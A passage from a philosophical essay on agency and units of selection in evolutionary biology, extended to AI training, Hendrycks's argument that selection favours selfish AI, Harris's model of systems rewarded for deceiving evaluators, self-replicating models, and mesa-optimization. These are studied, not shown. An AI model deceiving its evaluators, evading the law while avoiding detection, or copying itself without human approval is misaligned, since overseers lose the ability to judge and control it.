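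Okasha's third example is an imaginary gene that makes a mother mouse kill any pups that lack it. Suppose she has one copy and four of her eight pups inherit it. If she feeds all eight, half survive, including two with the gene. If she kills the four without it, the others get more milk and three survive. The killing leaves the gene in one more surviving pup, but leaves the mother with one fewer. A rare gene on another of her chromosomes, which each pup has an even chance of inheriting, averages one and a half surviving copies instead of two. We can explain the killing by its effect on one gene, but not by anything the mouse "wants".

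Wilson objects that people are often in conflict with themselves, and we still regard them as agents. He also points out that some plants produce no pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, which pass to the next generation through seeds. Okasha thinks this male sterility can be a goal of those genes but not of the plant. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria, or has decided to put up with them.

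He is right that unity comes in degrees. But "the plant tolerates it" would fit any harmful trait, so it doesn't help a biologist predict which ones to expect. The mitochondrial explanation does help, because it suggests that the responsible genes will be ones that gain nothing from pollen, and that genes carried in pollen will tend to evolve ways to restore pollen production. Unity of purpose therefore seems most useful as a test to apply to each trait separately.

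In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lloyd says that Okasha's evolved agents more or less reintroduce her distinction between interactors and the owners of adaptations. If so, asking whether genes, organisms or groups are agents is partly a new way of asking which of them own adaptations.

### The gene as agent

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins allowed himself to write as if genes had conscious aims, as long as he could translate this language back into respectable terms. He described a single selfish gene as trying to become more numerous in the gene pool. By "a gene" he meant every copy of an allele, so his agent was spread across many bodies.

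David Haig's work on imprinted genes makes it harder to say what this agent is. An imprinted gene acts differently depending on which parent it came from. Suppose a doe has each fawn by a different male, and an unborn fawn can take extra food from her. The food raises the fawn's chance of survival by 0.1 but costs the doe an average of 0.3 surviving fawns later. A rare gene that the fawn inherited from its mother has an even chance of being in each later fawn, so it gains 0.1 of a copy and loses 0.15. A rare gene from its father will not be in the later fawns, so it gains 0.1 and loses nothing. The fawn's inclusive fitness also rises slightly, because its average relatedness to the later fawns is 1/4 and it loses only 0.075. The two sets of genes in the same fawn therefore have opposite interests in how much food it takes.

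Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that this conflict makes sense only between individual pieces of DNA. The same allele comes from the mother in some fawns and from the father in others, so the allele as a whole is on neither side. A defender of Dawkins could reply that selection would favour an allele that makes a fawn demand more food when inherited from the father and less when inherited from the mother, but such an allele looks more like a strategy than an agent.

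Gardner and Welch, in *A formal theory of the selfish gene* (2011), develop this idea mathematically. They treat a single piece of DNA as the agent and its allele as the strategy it uses. Their optimization program, a device from economics, lists the agent's possible strategies and scores each by how well it serves the agent's aim. They show that selection produces the results one would expect if genes were trying to raise their scores. When genes affect each other's success, the right score is the gene's inclusive fitness. One piece of DNA can therefore sacrifice itself for others that are likely to carry the same allele, and Gardner and Welch conclude that the theory of the selfish gene is misnamed.

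Dawkins could answer that the allele still gains from such a sacrifice. Gardner and Welch accept that alleles can be the long-run beneficiaries of evolution but deny that this makes them agents. Their own theory seems more damaging to the gene's-eye view because it counts a trait as a gene's strategy only if that gene alone controls it. They admit that this severely limits what can be an adaptation of a gene. Allele F helps to lengthen a deer's legs but doesn't build them by itself. The poison and antidote of the t haplotype, whose genes are inherited as a block, come much closer to meeting the condition.

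Wilson raises a different problem with treating genes as agents. Okasha thinks that goal-directed behaviour, flexible responses and adaptations can each justify calling something an agent. Of these, genes have at most adaptations. Their unity of purpose is also trivial, because the only purpose anyone attributes to them is to leave more copies.

Wilson illustrates his doubts with the red fire ant. Workers that carry a particular allele of a gene called *Gp-9* decapitate queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell. Biologists usually call this a green-beard effect and treat the allele as the agent. Wilson asks why the worker couldn't be the agent instead, since the whole ant smells the queen and kills her. The answer depends on whether the killing also benefits the worker's other genes. If it does, we don't need to mention the allele's interests. If it benefits only *Gp-9* and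 genes near it on the chromosome, treating the ant as the agent hides why the behaviour spread and why genes elsewhere in the genome might evolve to stop it.

### The organism as agent

Alan Grafen had already used optimization programs to defend a more familiar agent, the organism. In *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (2006), he claimed to give the first fully explicit argument for the view, widely held by biologists who study whole organisms, that selection tends to make organisms act as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness.

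He set out to connect a description of purpose with a description of changes in gene frequency. In the first, the agents are individual animals, their strategies are traits or behaviours, and their score is inclusive fitness. If every animal has the best available strategy, selection changes no gene frequencies and no new variant can spread. If all the animals fall short of the best score by the same amount, frequencies still don't change, but some possible variant would spread if it appeared. If some animals do better than others, selection favours the genes that go with higher scores. Conversely, if selection is changing nothing and no possible variant could spread, every animal must have the best available strategy.

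Grafen's argument implies that when selection is still improving a deer's legs, it does so in the direction that an agent concerned with inclusive fitness would choose. It doesn't imply that the legs are perfect, because an optimization program defines a problem whether or not anyone has solved it.

In *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins attacked what he called the "central theorem", the idea that we should expect animals to maximize their own inclusive fitness. He argued that animals often work for the genes of others, as a reed warbler does when it feeds a young cuckoo. He meant his own central theorem, that of the extended phenotype, to replace this one.

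The warbler doesn't refute Grafen's argument, because a bird that can't tell a cuckoo from its own chick may still be using the best strategy open to it. Genes that bias their own transmission are a more serious problem, since Grafen assumes that transmission is fair. His 2006 model also assumes that the effects of social behaviour simply add together, so it doesn't cover the animals in the earlier example that could defend a burrow much better together than alone. The argument supports treating an organism as an agent when the same traits help all its genes spread, which is roughly Okasha's condition, but it can't show that this condition usually holds.

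Okasha concludes that no theorem justifies the general claim that selection maximizes fitness. He writes, in a line Wilson quotes, that adaptationism must "ultimately be justified on empirical rather than theoretical grounds". Gardner accepts that organisms are never perfectly adapted but thinks Okasha has missed the theory's purpose, which is to establish whose goal biologists should assume when they predict, for example, how many sons a fig wasp should have. They can then test the prediction without first deciding whether any wasp is perfectly adapted.

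*The gene's-eye view, major transitions and the formal darwinism project* (2014) suggests that Grafen should instead take genes as the maximizers, because biological individuals have adaptations only to the extent that the interests of their genes coincide. This explains well why organisms are agents when they are. But that isn't a reason to stop calling them agents, just as a team is still a team even though it depends on agreement among its players.

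### The group as agent

Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, apply the same test to groups, scoring each group by its average reproductive success. Their model has six links between optimization and selection. All six hold for groups of clones, and four hold if the members differ genetically but have equal expected success. If the members differ both genetically and in their success, none of the six is guaranteed.

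The difference between four and six comes from how new arrangements arise. Suppose a group would do best if one member dug and another stood guard, each because of a different mutation. In a group of clones, one mutation that switches on either job as needed would be in every member. In a mixed group, the two kinds of mutant may never meet, so the population can stay with an inferior arrangement even though no members of any group are competing with each other.

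The two groups of ten altruists and selfish animals fail the test. If we treated each group as an agent trying to maximize its output, we would expect it to become more altruistic, but altruists became less common in both.

Gardner and Grafen conclude that policing can't itself be a group adaptation. Honeybee workers police each other by eating each other's eggs, which reduces conflict inside the colony and so helps to make it an agent. Policing must therefore come before group adaptation. This seems right about how policing began. But once most of the conflict has gone, selection between colonies could improve the policing further, and by Gardner and Grafen's own test those improvements might be adaptations of the colony.

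A colony isn't an agent just because it has sterile workers. Ant workers that share the same father are more closely related to their sisters than to their brothers, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. Workers and queen can therefore have opposite interests in how many males to raise, even if they share an interest in building the nest and finding food.

Okasha and Gardner disagree about groups of clones. Suppose a herd of cloned deer escapes wolves because every member is fast. Okasha would call this a herd of fleet deer and attribute the adaptation to the individuals. Gardner says that the best speed for each deer is also the best speed for the herd, so we can validly attribute the adaptation to either one and make the same predictions. He compares this to a white blood cell swallowing a bacterium, which can be described as pursuing its own inclusive fitness or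 as part of the body's response to infection. Gardner is right if the aim is to predict the deer's speed, but Okasha's distinction still matters if we want to know whether selection has produced adaptations in how the deer interact.

Biologists have sometimes treated whole species as agents without meaning to. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of his 1966 book, Williams criticised one author for writing that bright colours are found in the "less valuable" members of a species, and another for suggesting that the males of some birds can live dangerously because the species doesn't need so many of them. He thought no modern biologist would say that a species has anything like a five-year plan, but that some were reasoning as if it did.

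### Mother Nature and Fisher's theorem

If natural selection were an agent trying to raise fitness, we would expect average fitness to rise, or at least not to fall. This happens in some simple models. With the survival rates in the sickle-cell example, average fitness rises from 0.908 when the frequency of S is 5 per cent to 0.911 when S reaches its balance point of one ninth. This is the highest average possible if people choose partners at random.

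R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930) equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. It covers only the change due to natural selection, not the total change. Many readers missed this and, because variance can't be negative, took Fisher to mean that fitness never decreases. George Price cleared up the misreading in 1972, as LaGatta recounts in *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022).

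A single large population of altruists and selfish animals shows how different these can be. Let fitness be 1 plus the fraction p of altruists in the population, less 0.2 for the altruists themselves. Average fitness is then

w̄ = 1 + p − 0.2p = 1 + 0.8p.

It is 1.8 if everyone is an altruist and 1.0 if nobody is. But a selfish animal always does 0.2 better than an altruist, so a few selfish animals are enough to start a decline.

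| Generation | Altruists | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.79 |
| 20 | 92% | 1.74 |
| 40 | 51% | 1.41 |
| 50 | 17% | 1.14 |
| 60 | 3% | 1.02 |

Fisher's theorem still holds here. When half the animals are altruists, altruists have a fitness of 1.3 and selfish animals 1.5, so the average is 1.4 and the variance is 0.01. If we use fitness itself as the trait in Price's equation, selection contributes the variance divided by the average, or about +0.007, which is how much average fitness would rise if each type kept having the same number of young. But altruists fall to 46.4 per cent of the next generation, so everyone gets less help and the fitness of both types drops by about 0.036. Average fitness therefore falls from 1.4 to 1.371.

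Fisher would have attributed the second change to a deteriorating environment, which for him included the other members of the population. The distinction is legitimate, but it gives little support to the idea that selection improves populations, because in this case selection causes the deterioration.

If we instead suppose that Mother Nature prefers whichever type currently has the higher fitness, her preferences can still be circular. In a Californian lizard that Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described in 1996, males come in three types, and each type can invade a population of one of the others. If selection were choosing between them, it would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, and no single goal ranks the types that way.

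Gardner uses Fisher's theorem differently, and thinks it matters because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its goal. He thinks a modified version does the same for inclusive fitness when relatives interact. The example with altruists fits this reading quite well. Selfishness is always best for an individual animal, whatever the others are doing, and this predicts the outcome correctly, whereas asking what Mother Nature would choose for the population gives the wrong answer.

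### Executing adaptations

Even when we can treat an animal as an agent whose goal is fitness, the animal need not seek fitness itself. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. Selection built mechanisms that tended to increase fitness in the environment where they evolved, and the animal now runs those mechanisms whether or not they still do so.

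In 1966, Williams had given the example of our ancestors' instinct to choose the sweetest fruit available, which was usually ripe and nutritious. Now the same instinct leads many people to eat more candy than fruit. He also mentioned female sticklebacks, which normally do well to choose the male with the reddest belly, but prefer grotesquely exaggerated models of a male to models with more normal colours and proportions. Williams thought that selection had favoured a mechanism that used fewer resources because, in normal conditions, it worked as well as one that used more.

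Okasha discusses plankton that swim up and down each day as the light changes. They respond mainly to the light, but the advantage is probably that they avoid predators. If an experimenter moved the light with a lamp, the plankton would presumably follow it even towards predators. The goal of avoiding predators may explain why the behaviour evolved, but the goal of keeping the light constant better predicts what the plankton will do next.

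Behavior that follows simple rules can look planned. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to survey the ground before they set off. Experiments suggest that the spider chooses its direction based on whether it sees horizontal lines. These lines usually lead it to the prey, so it doesn't need a plan.

Other animals probably have goals of their own. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make that food unattractive. If the rat presses less, the value of the food was guiding its behaviour, and if it continues to press, it is acting from habit. Dickinson thinks rats can pass this test and a stricter one of whether they understand that the lever produces the food. But the rat's goal is still food, and nothing in the experiment suggests that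 it cares how many copies of its genes there will be.

Tooby and Cosmides used the distinction to criticise researchers who looked for human adaptations by counting how many children people have today. These counts may show how selection is acting now, but they are poor evidence about which mechanisms it produced in the past, because people's surroundings have changed so much.

### Is it worth talking about agents?

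Godfrey-Smith thinks agent talk is useful in places but a trap when biologists turn to basic questions about evolution. He borrowed the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing hidden agendas behind everything that evolves. *Agential thinking* reports Daniel Dennett's complaint that Godfrey-Smith supported this charge with neither illuminating examples nor an extended argument. Dennett considered the charge a brilliant piece of propaganda against a useful way of thinking.

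Gardner also defends the practice as useful. Scientists often attribute to nature things that don't exist, such as perfectly straight lines and fractions of a rabbit. He adds that people find many problems much easier when they think about agents with goals, so biologists who think this way will notice patterns they would miss in tables of genotype frequencies.

Both sides have a point, but the dangers are more specific than "paranoia" suggests. When a biologist says that a mother rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they won't survive, the statement may be a harmless summary of why the behaviour evolved, or a false claim about what the rat knows. A prediction can also be wrong simply because the biologist chose the wrong agent, as in the case of the altruists. Gardner's approach requires biologists to say whose goal they have in mind and to justify the choice, which guards against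 the second mistake but not the first.

Other writers think "as if" is too cautious. In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), the philosopher Denis Walsh argues that organisms really do pursue goals, and that they respond to their surroundings as opportunities or obstacles. He considers what organisms do in pursuit of their goals to be one of the causes of evolution, which a theory that mentions only genes and selection leaves out. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* similarly holds that biologists can identify an organism's goals by observing its behaviour, and extends agency to communities of microbes. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024), Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé go further and argue that there is no life without agency.

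*Biological agency* rejects the stronger versions of this view, which claim that every organism has a capacity for self-determined activity that neither physiology, development nor natural selection can explain. It calls this claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a more moderate position. They try to say when goal-directedness applies to cells, tissues and organisms, and they note that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

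Walsh is right that organisms respond actively to their surroundings. A deer that grows a thicker coat in the cold is compensating for a disturbance, much as Nagel required, and its response may affect which alleles spread afterwards. But a physiologist can study how cold skin produces more hair, and an evolutionary biologist can study whether selection on the deer's ancestors produced that response. If both succeed, the deer's agency seems to have nothing left to explain. Walsh's view would be easier to assess if it predicted something about the coats that these studies did not.

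## What is selected when a machine learns

Engineers set up a procedure that adjusts a modern AI system in many small steps, rather than writing most of its rules themselves. Useful behaviour builds up over those steps, somewhat as the deer's legs lengthened over many generations. Whether this makes learning a kind of selection depends on which role in selection we are asking about.

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and large networks have many billions of them. Gradient descent changes the parameters to lower the loss, a score for how badly the network does on a set of examples. Suppose a network has only one parameter, w, and predicts wx from an input x. If the right answer for x = 2 is 6, and w is 1, the network predicts 2 and its squared error is 16. The gradient, the rate at which the error changes as w rises, is −16, so raising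 w lowers the error. Raising w by 0.05 times the size of the gradient, or 0.8, brings it to 1.8 and reduces the error to 5.76. In a large network, the computer calculates a rate for every parameter, changes them all at once and repeats the process with fresh examples. Language models learn to predict the next word in this way.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer but somebody can score the result. The system tries actions and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) describes a common family of methods, called policy gradient, that changes the parameters behind the policy to raise the expected reward. Whether an action becomes more likely depends on how its reward compares with the policy's average. An action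 that earns 0.6 becomes more likely if the average is 0.5 and less likely if it is 0.7.

Lloyd's four questions have unfamiliar answers in a single training run. An allele becomes common by having more copies, but training can change the values of the same parameters without copying anything. The network meets its environment as a whole, as a deer does when wolves chase it, because the loss or reward depends on the network's output and not on any one parameter. Any adaptation also belongs most naturally to the whole network, since training shapes all of it, though it may build parts with particular jobs. No long-run beneficiary is obvious. A company may copy the finished network onto thousands of computers, but those copies come too late to influence the training. However, a tendency to act in a rewarded way does become more common during training, and in this respect training can be exactly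 like selection.

### The replicator equation

Suppose that a learner repeatedly chooses among a few fixed actions. Let p_i be the probability of action i, f_i its reward, and f̄ the average reward when each action counts in proportion to its probability. A method called natural policy gradient changes the probabilities at the rate

dp_i/dt = p_i(f_i − f̄).

Biologists call this the replicator equation. In biology, p_i is the share of a population that belongs to type i, and f_i is that type's fitness. A learner that picks an action half the time corresponds to a population in which half the members always pick it. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes this equivalence.

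If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and each starts with a probability of 0.5, the average reward is 0.5. The better action's probability initially rises at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25, and the other's falls at the same rate. The better action's probability reaches 0.73 after one unit of time and 0.88 after two.

Computers learn in separate steps, but the likeness to natural selection still holds. According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), natural policy gradient in that case amounts to an older procedure called multiplicative weights, which multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on the reward and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for the spread of fast deer does the same, with W_F and W_S as the factors. With a step size of 1, the factors for the two actions are e (about 2.72) and 1, so the better action's new probability is 0.5e/(0.5e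 + 0.5), which is again 0.73.

The match depends on using the "natural" version of policy gradient. Programs usually store a policy as a set of scores, which a formula called softmax turns into probabilities. Ordinary policy gradient follows the steepest path for the scores, while the natural version measures each step by how much the probabilities change. Hennes and colleagues show that the ordinary version multiplies each action's advantage by its probability once more than the replicator equation does. With the same two actions, this extra factor slows learning most when the better action is rare.

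| Probability of the better action | Rate of increase, replicator equation | Rate of increase, ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

The ordinary method is half as fast as the new one in the top row and about one-fiftieth as fast in the bottom row, so no single change of step size would make the two methods agree. Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the effect with matching pennies, a game that one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin. Their learner faced an opponent who played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails after that. By the time of the switch, ordinary policy gradient had made tails so improbable that the learner was slow to return to it. The new method removes the extra factor with a one-line change to the program, and it also adapted faster in three card games.

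*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) calls ordinary policy gradient a "warped" version of the replicator equation and points out another difference between the two. Suppose that two equally good actions have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a useless one has the remaining 0.4. Under the replicator equation, the good actions keep their ratio of two to one as the useless one disappears. Under ordinary policy gradient, that ratio grows, although the more probable action is no better. Biologists would not call this selection for the more probable action, since both good actions have the same fitness.

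### One network and no population

The replicator equation describes a population of types, but training usually adjusts a single network. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, because many of them are single entities that cannot generate it. A single network that nobody copies does not meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection.

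The mathematics of the two processes can still take the same form. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation and derives

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, or in the average traits of a population. The force f is the slope of performance or fitness on those traits, and the metric M determines how far a given slope moves them. The bias b covers other steady influences, such as momentum, which keeps a learner moving in the direction of its earlier steps. The term ξ is random noise.

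Suppose relative fitness rises by 0.2 for each unit of leg length and the variance in leg length is 0.25. Selection then raises average leg length by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. A network parameter with a slope of 0.2 and a step size of 0.25 also changes by 0.05. Frank shows that as a population concentrates around its average, the slope found by comparing its members becomes the gradient at a single point. Other ways of measuring distance can then replace the variance as M.

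This replacement is where the processes differ. The variance is a property of the deer, and if their legs were all the same length, selection would change nothing. A programmer chooses the step size, so a single network can keep learning without any variants to compare. Frank suggests that a popular method called Adam compensates by using the network's own past parameter values as if they were a population spread over time. But those values never competed with one another. Frank describes his law as a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis, so it can show that learning and selection share a form without showing that a network contains competing replicators.

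Vitaly Vanchurin and colleagues make the comparison in the other direction. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) treats biological evolution as learning that happens at several levels at once and reduces a loss function. That may suit the slow improvement of a deer's legs, but it is harder to apply to the population in which altruists gave way to selfish animals and everyone's fitness fell, unless the loss is something other than low average fitness.

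### Aimed changes and shared parameters

Mutations in deer generally arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection can only favour those that happen to occur. Gradient descent calculates which small change would help. In a network with a million parameters, a random change of the same size would typically alter the loss by about a thousandth as much, and half of such changes would make it worse. De Vries's image of a sieve does not fit gradient descent, because there are no failed variants to discard. But the calculation uses only the slope at the network's present position, so, like selection, it cannot favour a change that makes the network worse now but leads to a gain many steps later.

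The replicator equation also assumes that each action has a probability of its own. In a network, the same parameters affect behaviour in many situations. Suppose a chatbot agrees with its user half the time, both in casual conversation and on medical claims, and one parameter governs both. If rewards in casual conversation raise the probability of agreeing there to 73 per cent, it also rises to 73 per cent for medical claims, although nobody has rewarded agreement on those. Further training on medical claims could correct this, but only if the network can learn to treat the two situations differently.

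Genes, like a model's parameters, often have several effects, but recombination keeps combining them with different genes. Dawkins compared this process to a rowing coach who keeps reshuffling his crews. Gradient descent is more like a coach who keeps one crew and calculates how much faster the boat would go if each man pulled a little harder. His calculations are useful for improving that crew, but they don't show how well any of the men would row in another.

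### Parameters, pathways and whole models

In machine learning, the candidates for the unit of selection range from single parameters to whole families of models. A single parameter lasts through training, but it has no rivals for its place, leaves no copies, and has an effect that depends on the parameters around it. The whole network also lasts, because neither death nor recombination breaks it up during training, so small improvements can accumulate in it. The argument from permanence therefore gives no reason to prefer the network's smallest parts as the unit of selection.

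Subnetworks, groups of parameters that work together, are copied only if someone builds a system that copies them. Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at DeepMind did so in 2017 with PathNet, a large network made of modules. A pathway is a list of modules to use for a task. The program tries two pathways and replaces the worse one with a randomly changed copy of the better one. The pathway is both a replicator and an interactor, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters inside its modules.

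In ordinary reinforcement learning, behavioural tendencies are the best candidates for what is selected. When a program learns from actions it has tried, a rewarded action changes the parameters and so helps cause similar actions later. These later actions come close to meeting Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate. The mixtures of policies in the 2026 paper on generalization failures make such tendencies explicit, since each policy has its own share of the mixture and its own reward. In most networks, the boundaries between tendencies are much less clear.

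Whole models can be units of selection in the full Darwinian sense. In population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, many networks learn side by side with different settings, such as step sizes. From time to time, the program replaces the parameters and settings of a network that is doing badly with those of one that is doing well, then varies the settings. A copied network passes on everything it has learned, so it meets the criterion for replicators that Dawkins's stick insect failed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian evolution and distinguishes it from Darwinian selection among variants that already exist.

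*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether small language models could reproduce themselves with heritable variation. Selection made them better at replicating, and in longer lineages the content that affected success adapted while neutral content drifted. A lineage that came to copy itself perfectly stopped evolving. The only real large language model in the study, one of the smallest available, could not pass on its full competence within the computing budget. The experiments therefore show that such replication is possible in principle, but they do not show that current commercial systems can do it.

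Developers and users also keep some model lines and drop others. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying customers. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats training within one run as development, and selection as what happens to lineages of models that people copy, retain or abandon. This distinction seems right for most current systems, though a new model may inherit its design, data or training methods from its predecessors without inheriting any of their parameters. A model line is therefore closer to Griesemer's reproducer than to Dawkins's replicator.

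### Hendrycks on selfish AI

In the best-known argument that selection will make AI dangerous, the units of selection are model lines. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, newer ones resemble older ones, and some spread more than others. Companies and armies compete, so they will tend to adopt whichever systems work best, even if those systems are somewhat less safe. He expects the most influential AI systems to be selfish, because selection of this kind usually favours selfish behaviour. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it.

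Meeting Lewontin's conditions proves little by itself. Hendrycks says that car designs, languages and musical genres also meet them but are not agents and pose no comparable threat. The argument depends mostly on which traits will help an AI system spread.

It also depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks applies the word to behaviour that spreads an AI system's information at the expense of others, whether or not the system has a selfish motive. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that a trait can be selfish in the sense used for genes and still be harmless. One could say that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels, but the dogs are gentle.

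Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that the development of AI resembles breeding more than selection in the wild. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, so domesticated does not necessarily mean safe. People have also bred fighting dogs and could build AI weapons.

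Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He thinks competition leaves developers with little choice, because a company that selects against selfish traits may lose to one that doesn't. People may also come to depend on a system before they discover what is wrong with it, or grow too fond of it to switch it off. He predicted that people would be outraged at suggestions of destroying charming systems. The protests over GPT-4o fit that prediction fairly well, although OpenAI still made the decision.

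Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can favour safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want to travel safely, and flying has become much safer, with help from regulators. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft or nuclear reactors and that its workings are harder to understand. The comparison with airlines also depends on customers being able to recognise a failure. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a user may never find out that a chatbot's confident answer was wrong.

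Breeders who picked the best-laying hens also favoured bullying, until Muir selected whole cages instead of individual birds. The breeding went wrong without competition between companies or any wish for a bad result. The case supports Hendrycks because it shows that human selection can produce a trait nobody wanted. It also supports Boudry and Friederich, because a breeder who noticed the problem changed the criterion.

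*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a similar problem in AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. If the evaluators' score is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving them, a system with 5 points for capability and 2 for deception outscores an honest one with 6 for capability. Harris proves that, under certain assumptions, selection then favours both capability and deception. Boudry and Friederich had objected that an AI system would try to deceive its evaluators only if it was already selfish. Harris's result does not require selfishness, just as a cuckoo's egg can deceive a warbler without intending to. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with purely objective tests. That would remove the reward for flattering a judge, but objective measures can also favour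 harmful traits, as counting each hen's eggs did.

Both sides accept that selection without human control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems would "go feral" if they began to copy themselves without supervision, though intelligent systems might then plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says they overstate how close the ecosystem scenario is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

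Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Control of reproduction would be natural to measure, for example as the share of running copies a system had started without any person's approval. This control may be partial, as it is with house cats, since people feed them but most choose their own mates.

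## Does a trained system want what it was selected for?

A breeder who keeps only the friendliest puppies in each litter judges them by what they do. Some of the dogs may like people, and others may have learned that friendly dogs get fed. AI developers have the same difficulty, because a loss or reward scores a system's output and not its reasons. An argument from human evolution concludes that a system could score well throughout training and still want something else:

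1. Natural selection favoured human traits because they spread the genes behind them.
2. It produced people who want food, sex, status and children, and who seldom care how many copies of their genes exist.
3. Satisfying those wants used to spread genes, but in a world with contraception and junk food it often doesn't.
4. Training also changes a system according to its results and not according to what it wants.
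5. So a trained system may come to want things that merely accompanied good results in training, and may pursue them at the expense of those results once its circumstances change.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its usual form. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made it central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Soares summed it up on the Clearer Thinking podcast as "You don't get what you train for." The conclusion above is only that a mismatch may happen, but the book's argument depends on a much stronger claim, that a mismatch is very likely and that in a superhuman system it would kill us.

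### Purposes and goals

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is the job that a designer or a learning process shaped it for, from its goal, which is whatever the system itself works towards. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal. They call something an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. If a learning algorithm, which is itself an optimizer, produces a network that is also one, they call the network a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below". Programmers write the learning algorithm's objective but not the network's, which is whatever produced good results in training.

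By this definition, plants have no goals, since they only carry out responses that selection has fixed. People plan, so they can do things that selection never tested, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. This resembles Tooby and Cosmides's point that organisms execute adaptations, except that here one of the adaptations is a planner with its own objectives.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when training would favour a planner. Suppose there are N situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training can do P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. If the network does x bits of searching for itself in each situation, and building that ability costs training f(x) bits, each situation gets

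(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Training has to divide its remaining effort among all the situations, while the network can devote its whole search to the one it is in. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best value of x is N/2, which is 5 bits for ten situations and 20 for forty. Varied tasks therefore favour networks that search for themselves, though the model leaves open what they will search for.

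### By whose standard people failed

Whether people who use contraception have failed at what evolution "trained" them for depends on the unit of selection.

If we count only offspring, a woman who has one child when she could have had four falls short by three. Under inclusive fitness, she could make up for this by helping a full sister raise more than six extra children. Few people use contraception for that purpose, so most people who use it still fall short by this measure, although some devoted aunts and uncles do not.

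The result is different if the standard is the gene, because an allele succeeds or fails relative to its alternatives. If every couple in a population went from six children to two, no allele would lose any of its share, since only differences between people affect it. Suppose that 10 per cent of people carry an allele that makes them slightly keener on having children, and that they have 2.1 children for every 2.0 that others have. In the simple model without mating, their share reaches about 15 per cent after ten generations. The contraceptive pill has existed for only two or three generations, so contraception shows what people do soon after their surroundings change, before selection has had much time to respond. A trained system gets no similar correction after its surroundings change unless its developers keep training it.

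Genes in one body can also have opposite interests, as a fawn's imprinted genes do, so nobody could serve them all. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls passing on our genes a "single, unified objective", which is too simple, as it more or less admits in a footnote.

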